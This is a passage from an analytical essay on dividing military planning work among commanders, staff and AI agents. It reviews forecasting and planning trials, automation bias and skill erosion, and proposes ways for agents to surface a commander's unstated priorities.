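| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate test against people with outstanding forecasting records. Still, four of the ten Metaculus professionals beat every individual bot. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a staff that asks whichever chatbot is at hand can't count on a professional's accuracy.

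A good forecasting bot would still help many staffs. The national security officials in Friedman's study were badly overconfident, and a model could give them a better estimate of whether an allied parliament will vote to bring its troops home. But a commander usually needs to know how the vote will go if the brigade shells the town and if it doesn't. The brigade will do only one of these, so Metaculus can score only one of the two forecasts. A model's good results on ordinary questions are some reason to trust its conditional forecasts, but less than they are to trust its ordinary ones, because shelling the town may change the politics in ways that can't be seen in earlier votes.

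Better forecasts also can't supply the weights in the Doolittle Raid formula, so someone still has to decide how much each group counts.

### What the model has not read

If a brigade holds a town sacred to an ally and its commander asks a language model whether to withdraw, the model can probably explain why the town is sacred, what happened when other armies gave up such places, and how the ally's parties voted on the war. All of this is public knowledge, and the model may have more of it than the commander. But the decision also depends on information that is not in any public text.

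A language model may have learned a great deal about exhaustion in the trenches at Verdun and still have no information about the present state of the brigade's own soldiers, such as whether the battalion in the town slept last night. A staff can give it sickness figures, supply records and transcripts of the evening radio reports. It might even detect that a company's reports have been getting shorter all week, which a busy operations officer could miss. But if a captain hides his company's condition from the colonel, the software won't have that information either.

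The commander may also have private political guidance. For example, the ally's defence minister may have told him over dinner that the government will collapse if the town is lost. A model on a classified network can take in secret documents, but the minister may have spoken over dinner because he wanted no written record. The commander would have to decide whether typing the remark into a planning system, where other officers might see it, would break a confidence. If he leaves it out, the model will treat the ally's public statements as a complete account of the ally's position.

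A route planner that has no information about morale or politics produces only a route. A language model without that information can still write a confident paragraph about a battalion's morale, based on what is usually true of tired battalions, and a reader may not notice that nobody supplied any facts about this one. The Stakeholder Mapper shows its source passages, which offers some protection because an officer can see whether a statement about the battalion comes from last night's report or has no source.

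The commander's own priorities are the hardest to supply, because he may not know how many soldiers he would risk to keep the ally in the war until he has to choose. A model can help by presenting a concrete choice, such as whether he would still hold the town if fifty people would probably die. Without an answer, it can still recommend a plan, but the plan will depend on a balance between the soldiers and the alliance that the commander did not choose. A different model might weigh them differently and recommend withdrawing.

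## How should planning be divided between commander, staff and software agents?

A language model can recommend that a brigade hold a town even though the commander has never decided how many soldiers he would risk for it. Whether anyone notices this omission before the order goes out depends on who does which part of the planning. Armed forces have begun to test new ways of dividing the work, mainly to see how much time software agents can save.

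### Two students against fourteen

At the US Army's staff college, 14 students did mission analysis the usual way while two others used AI agents. Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Skyler Kepley, a student, describe the trial in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

The pair built four agents on a Palantir platform called Vantage. One agent read the scenario, Army doctrine and the commander's guidance, and listed tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. Another dealt only with intelligence, such as the terrain and the enemy's likely positions. A third combined their work into a timeline, a mission statement and criteria for judging courses of action. The fourth, which had no access to the original documents, turned all this into a briefing.

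The 14 students took about 5 hours, although the times listed for their analysis, slides and rehearsal add up to 5.5. The two students with agents took 2 hours, including one hour setting up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the larger group spent about 70 person-hours and the pair spent 4, so the saving in labour was much larger than the 3 hours saved in elapsed time.

Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on visuals. The intelligence section scored only 30 percent because the agent could describe a map but couldn't draw one. They did find the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'.

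These percentages measure how closely the agents' products matched the human ones, with 100 percent meaning an exact match. An agent's briefing would therefore have scored lower for including a danger that all 14 students had missed, but not for repeating their mistakes. The article doesn't name the raters or explain how they arrived at their figures.

The AI briefing lacked some elements, including risk assessments. Weist and Kepley attribute the omissions to gaps in the instructions they gave the agents. A staff might use the risk assessment to warn that the troops are exhausted or that a town's elders could turn against the brigade. Officers who have done mission analysis by hand would probably notice if it was missing, but a commander reading a fluent briefing in a hurry might not. The article reports no test of how either team handled morale, politics or symbolic importance.

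### Four hundred times faster

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, in the summer of 2025, software teams had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI tools were 400 times faster, taking 0.8 seconds per course of action compared with 320 for the staff.

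Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Claude said that the errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the type of sensor needed in particular weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more positive and puts the software's accuracy on par with human performance. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes the difference in tone. Both accounts could be accurate, because people working under time pressure also produce plans that fail.

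Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If an officer needs one minute to check each solution, checking 6,000 would take 100 hours. A staff would therefore look only at the few that the software ranked highest. The ranking rule would then limit the commander's options, and it might count fuel and time but not an ally's reaction.

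In DASH-3, in September 2025, tools from six companies and an Air Force team produced courses of action for more varied problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the operators typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were valid.

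The 97 percent is the best result among several tools, and the Air Force published no figures for the others, so comparing it with the typical human result overstates the software's advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the human participants often forgot or misremembered them under pressure. The makers of the best tool had also prepared the data and translated the written parts for it in advance.

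The result still matters despite these caveats, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems while tired and forget details they have read. But Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

The briefing pack included the commander's intent, so the tools had a stated purpose to work from. The published results don't show how well the plans served that purpose. The tools considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, and organisers had to add weather effects by hand. A plan could be viable and tactically valid by these criteria and still break up an alliance.

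The Air Force has continued these tests, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in another battle management experiment. In the latest DASH experiment, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) quotes one of the experiment's leaders as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental capacity. In the MokSAF experiments, players whose software saved them several minutes used the time to refine their own routes.

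### The 36 percent claim

Scale AI, the company behind the Thunderforge planning software, promises a more modest 36 percent cut in strategic and operational planning time. The figure appears in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an e-book. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of a Breaking Defense item about the e-book, attributes the number to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" and says the teams' output was at least as good as that of control groups.

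Neither page names the organisation, the number of teams or the method, so for now the claim is Scale AI's own. The two versions also differ in substance, because the summary says that teams completed *mission analysis* 36 percent faster, and mission analysis is only one step in planning. If it takes 30 percent of a staff's planning time, and the software cuts that part by 36 percent, the overall saving is

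$$0.30 \times 0.36 \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 percent. A trial with control groups would still be stronger evidence than the staff college's, and worth publishing in full.

A study of cyber defence came closer to testing judgments about priorities. At NATO's Locked Shields exercise in 2025, 17 teams of experts received the same scenario and order. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi compared their plans with an AI agent's on two decisions: which systems to defend first and how to allocate resources. He concludes that AI can speed up such planning significantly, but people are still needed in a complex environment. Whether to protect a hospital's network before an ammunition depot's is partly a question of values. Agreement with the experts would show that the agent had learned their priorities, which a particular government might not share.

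### "The machine said it was okay"

On 18 July 2025 a team at the US Army War College used Scale AI's Donovan system in a wargame about the Pacific. The organisers had at first discouraged the players from using it because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as they had permission, the players asked it for a solution. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the plan it recommended looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

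This case involved both anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later thinking towards it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. A staff can anchor on a human idea just as easily, and nine out of ten participants in Thunholm's experiments settled on a course of action early without any AI. Automation bias made the player keep defending the plan after the team had found the flaw.

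Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how a team without Donovan fared in the same game. The flaw the players found also concerned resources, which software can check easily. They would have been less likely to discover that the plan offended an ally, since that may not become obvious in a wargame the way running out of fuel does.

Better software doesn't automatically solve this, because people may check it less carefully. Suppose a tool's plans are sound 70 percent of the time and the staff catches nine out of ten bad ones. The share of all plans that are bad and get through is

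$$0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03$$

Now suppose a better tool is right 97 percent of the time, but the staff has relaxed and catches only one bad plan in ten. The share that gets through is

$$0.03 \times 0.90 = 0.027$$

so a tenfold improvement in the software has barely made the commander safer. The catch rates are invented, and the published accounts of the staff college trial and DASH do not say how many of the software's errors people caught. Weist and Kepley acknowledge the danger of automation bias and answer that human validation reduces it. That may be right, but their trial didn't measure how well the validation worked.

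Staff can also trust software too little. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), an article about Pentagon staff work, lists both a dangerous surrender to automation bias under stress and a failure to trust valid machine outputs. A staff that rejects the good 97 percent of outputs along with the bad 3 percent gains nothing from the software. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. But comfort is a poor goal in itself. One DASH-3 participant said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. That was reasonable if she had expected worse, but she also needed to know which 20 percent to fix.

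### Should staffs shrink?

Benjamin Jensen, an international relations scholar and Army reserve officer, argues in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* that armies should rebuild their staffs around AI agents. Headquarters have grown with every new kind of information they handle, until coordination takes up much of their effort. A staff of $n$ people has $\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$ pairs who may need to keep each other informed, so a staff of 14 has 91 pairs and a staff of two has one. Large command posts are also easy to find and hit, as the Russians learned at a place in Ukraine nicknamed the "Graveyard of Command Posts".

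Jensen expects agents to take over routine estimates and slides, leaving a smaller staff with more time to ask "what if". His team at CSIS compared ways of organising such a staff in three scenarios: a blockade, a missile campaign and an island landing. He writes that one approach worked best in all three, with people and agents continuously revising the plan and keeping a set of options ready for the commander, but he doesn't explain in the article how the team measured this.

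Some of his case is hard to dispute, particularly the point that a headquarters must survive to weigh political effects at all. Adding software to an unchanged staff may also waste the software. A War on the Rocks article on trials at the Marine Corps staff college makes the related point that planning teams designed before generative AI may make little use of powerful tools unless they adapt.

But staff officers also bring knowledge that isn't in the documents. One may have seen the bridge's eastern ramp flood, and another may have a cousin in the town. Suppose each officer has a 10 percent chance, independently, of knowing some unrecorded fact that would change the plan. The chance that at least one of them knows it is

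$$1 - 0.9^{14} \approx 0.77$$

with 14 officers, but only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ with two. The larger staff gets the benefit only if the officer speaks up, and in Belgrade the one who suspected a mistake failed to stop it. A small staff could recover some of the loss by telephoning people outside the headquarters, if the time it has saved leaves room for the calls.

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay expect AI to make military organisations more complex instead of leaner. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper cars raise the demand for fuel. Predictions are useful only with good data and judgment about which outcomes matter, so both become more valuable. A staff that needs a day to forecast an ally's reaction to one plan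 may not bother. If it can forecast the reactions to 50 plans in a minute, the commander has to decide far more often whether a plan is worth the reaction.

Goldfarb and Lindsay, writing before language models were common in headquarters, argue persuasively that judgment is needed, but that doesn't guarantee anyone will exercise it. A busy commander may accept a model's default balance between soldiers' lives and political goodwill without realising there was a choice to make.

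### Is a statement of intent enough?

Some writers would leave the commander little to do during the fighting except state a purpose. Lacey (2026) forecasts in *Humanity's Last Order* that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the early, decisive engagements of a war, and that any military that keeps people in or even on the loop will lose. Lacey concludes, surprisingly, that officers will therefore need a deeper understanding of war than ever. This makes some sense, because a commander who can't correct the software during a battle has to foresee more before it starts.

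Lacey's forecast depends on AI that can perform every cognitive task at least as well as people. Even if the forecast comes true, his argument from speed applies only where seconds decide the outcome, as in defending ships against a salvo of missiles. A commander considering whether to hold a town sacred to an ally usually has hours or days, and he doesn't have to decide sooner just because the enemy has faster software.

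Nichols also wants officers to command agents through intent, and he has tried it. Agents in his Maryland basement track down underpriced AI hardware around the clock, even when he is unreachable. He says he learned to give them intent by failing and refining it. He adds that the commander must own all the risk, because an agent, unlike a human subordinate, cannot be made answerable for a task.

His other advice is to qualify agents on specific tasks, because their abilities are uneven. In test results he cites, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. People usually assume that a captain who can plan a river crossing can also read a timetable. Commanders who assume the same of agents will trust them with the wrong tasks. Buying graphics cards is also an easy case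 for intent, because agents can judge their success by the price, whereas they have no such measure of whether they have kept a town's goodwill.

Intent works between people partly because they share a great deal that it leaves out. Wilcox and Metcalf base their defence of mission command, the American philosophy of giving subordinates a purpose and letting them work out how to achieve it, on this shared background. Mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Army doctrine separates the art of command, which includes intuition and morale, from the science of control, which covers staff procedures and information systems. Wilcox and Metcalf would let AI help with the science but not with the art. They say good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops that no automated process can copy, and that whoever briefs a plan must understand it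 well enough to take responsibility for the consequences.

The argument about ownership is stronger than the one about emotion. A commander's bond with his troops can inform him, but it can also mislead him, for instance by making him believe that a favourite regiment will never break. But if the officer who briefs a plan can't explain why the column goes by the quarry, nobody in the room can tell whether the reason still holds when the quarry floods, and the people who receive the plan can't use their initiative sensibly.

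Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) divides the work by whether an action can be undone. Agents might redirect a surveillance aircraft or draft courses of action on their own, while anything involving escalation or strikes would need a person's explicit approval. This is a useful first division, and the paper discusses the risk of "wrong influence", meaning recommendations that steer judgment without being false, more openly than one might expect from a company that sells such systems. But an action that can be physically reversed may still have lasting political effects. Pilgrims who see a drone circling over their shrine may remember it for years after it is recalled.

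These writers disagree more about whether a person can judge a plan well without having worked on it than about who should make the final decision. Jensen's commander chooses from a set of options, and Lacey's states a purpose in advance. Wilcox and Metcalf think understanding comes from doing the planning. Schmitt and Klein support them by observing that people often come to understand a problem by trying out a solution. Their view also fits the finding that MokSAF's corridor agent had an advantage when teams had time to revise. But generals have always chosen among plans drawn up by others, and seeing several finished options can teach a commander what he cares about.

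### Does delegation wear away experience?

If officers stop planning, they may lose the practice that builds tacit knowledge. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that routinely passing mental work to machines could erode judgment that takes a whole career to build, and Canter worries that too much automation will weaken critical thinking in government staffs. Both are predictions made without measuring officers before and after they began using agents.

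Delegating planning to agents could plausibly weaken commanders' intuition. Kahneman and Klein found that reliable intuition needs long practice with prompt feedback, and commanders get little of either. Suppose an officer would plan 40 operations and exercises by hand over several years, but agents plan 30 of them. He then has only ten chances to predict something, see what happens and correct himself. The effect might not appear for a decade, because today's senior officers learned to plan without agents and can still spot what a briefing has left out.

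Some staff work teaches little judgment, though, such as copying fuel figures between incompatible spreadsheets. Canter divides staff assignments into stages, from receiving the task and deciding who will do it, through analysis and writing, to following up. He argues that an organisation should ask where to automate rather than whether to. On that view, an army could have software do the copying while officers continue to do the analysis. But even routine work can inform an officer, since one who telephones each company for its sickness figures may notice something in a sergeant's voice that the figures don't show.

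Time spent on the work is also a poor guide to what people have learned from it. In the Army's tacit knowledge study, months in the job did not predict officers' leadership ratings at any level. That study did not cover planning, but it gives some reason to doubt that repetition alone produces expertise. Officers also cannot lose a skill they never had, and the DASH-3 crews, who were mostly trained in air operations, produced valid options less than half the time when working without AI.

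Agents might even give officers more practice. According to *Media Monitor*, building a simulation scenario usually takes weeks of specialist coding, but AI agents can do it in hours. If that is accurate, officers could play many more wargames. In the staff college trial, the AI team finished in two-fifths of the time, so a class could in principle analyse five problems in the hours it now spends on two. Friedman found that two minutes of training improved officials' estimates, which suggests that the right feedback can work quickly.

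Extra games would help only if their outcomes resembled those of real war and officers made the decisions themselves. Reading and approving an agent's plan is different practice from producing one, and nobody in these trials compared what the two teach. An army could investigate by having staffs plan one exercise each quarter without agents and judging the results by the same standard each time to see whether they decline. For daily use, Wilcox and Metcalf similarly recommend that a staff stop using the software whenever it begins to weaken their grasp of the plan, and work without it until they have regained that grasp.

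### Keeping the commander's concerns in the plan

Four changes to the way people and agents work together would address the problems above. They catch different failures.

| Change | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People think before they see the agent's plan | Anchoring on a flawed plan | Concerns that they also overlook |
| The agent restates the constraints it understood | Misread instructions | Instructions that nobody gave |
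| The agent asks about missing constraints | Concerns that people forgot to state | Concerns that neither side thinks of |
| The agent offers plans that differ on the contested value | A balance of values that the commander didn't choose | Values on which all the plans agree |

Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people work on a problem before "running it by" the software. A delay alone may not be enough. In the July wargame the organisers tried to hold the players back, but they still anchored on Donovan's plan. The players needed something of their own to compare it with. Before opening the tool, an operations officer could spend five minutes writing down the purpose, the scarcest resources and any result that would make a plan unacceptable. It is better not to write a full plan yet, because the officer may then anchor on that.

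Having the agent restate its constraints copies what a soldier does when he reads an order back over the radio. In the earlier example, a model with a 2 percent chance of misreading each of 20 instructions misread something in about one plan in three. Suppose the commander spots and corrects four out of five misreadings when he sees them restated. The chance of an error in each instruction falls from 0.02 to 0.004, and

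$$0.996^{20} \approx 0.92$$

so only about one plan in 13 would contain a misreading. This works best if the agent gives consequences along with the words. "No heavy vehicles near the school" merely repeats the rule, while "so the ambulances will also take the detour" shows the commander what he has ordered.

Restatement matters even more when commanders speak their instructions aloud. A team writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point considers converting speech into doctrinal text the most important use of AI it observed, because commanders don't naturally think in finished paragraphs. The conversion removes much of the work of translation, but it could also turn "I'd rather they didn't use the main street" into a prohibition, because written orders have few conventional ways to express reluctance. The same team found that an AI-drafted mission analysis changed how staff members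 behaved, because they began with a structured draft instead of empty paragraphs. The team regards this as a benefit, and for a tired staff it probably is, but a draft also strongly anchors the thinking of the people who revise it.

An agent that asks questions can bring out a concern before it becomes an objection. To avoid wasting the commander's time, it should ask mainly when the answer would change the plan. If the road past a school is 12 minutes quicker than the detour, the agent can ask whether keeping tanks away from the school is worth 12 minutes. It doesn't need to ask if the detour is quicker. It should also ask at least one open question, such as whether anything not written down would make the plan unacceptable. A commander with private guidance from an ally's minister could then reply that the town must not fall, without saying where he learned this.

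Plans that differ on the contested value help a commander who can't state his priorities in the abstract. Suppose an agent presents three ways of dealing with the sacred town, with made-up estimates of the brigade's losses:

| Plan | What the brigade holds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | The whole town | 50 |
| B | Only the quarter around the shrine | 20 |
| C | Nothing | 5 |

If the commander chooses B, he accepts 15 more deaths than in C to keep the shrine, but refuses 30 more to keep the rest of the town. He can make this choice without being asked what the shrine is worth. The 300 solutions per problem in DASH-2 would be less useful to him if they all held the whole town by slightly different routes.

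This method lets the agent, or whoever instructs it, choose the alternatives. Schmitt recalled that staffs used to present their favourite plan as the middle option, and B has the same advantage. An agent could reduce the effect by withholding its recommendation until the commander has chosen, and by letting him ask for a plan between any two. It can't help if the disagreement is about something else, such as whether the brigade should be in the country at all.

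A headquarters with ten minutes has time only for the restatement and the open question. With a day to plan, it could use all four changes and have a second officer examine whatever the software ranked low. None of the trials described here compared these methods with one another, but doing so would be fairly simple. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people to analyse the same data with or without an AI tool. An army could randomly assign planning teams to the four methods. The organisers would first tell each team's commander privately about one concern that appears in none of the documents, such as a promise to village elders. They would then count how many finished plans kept the promise.
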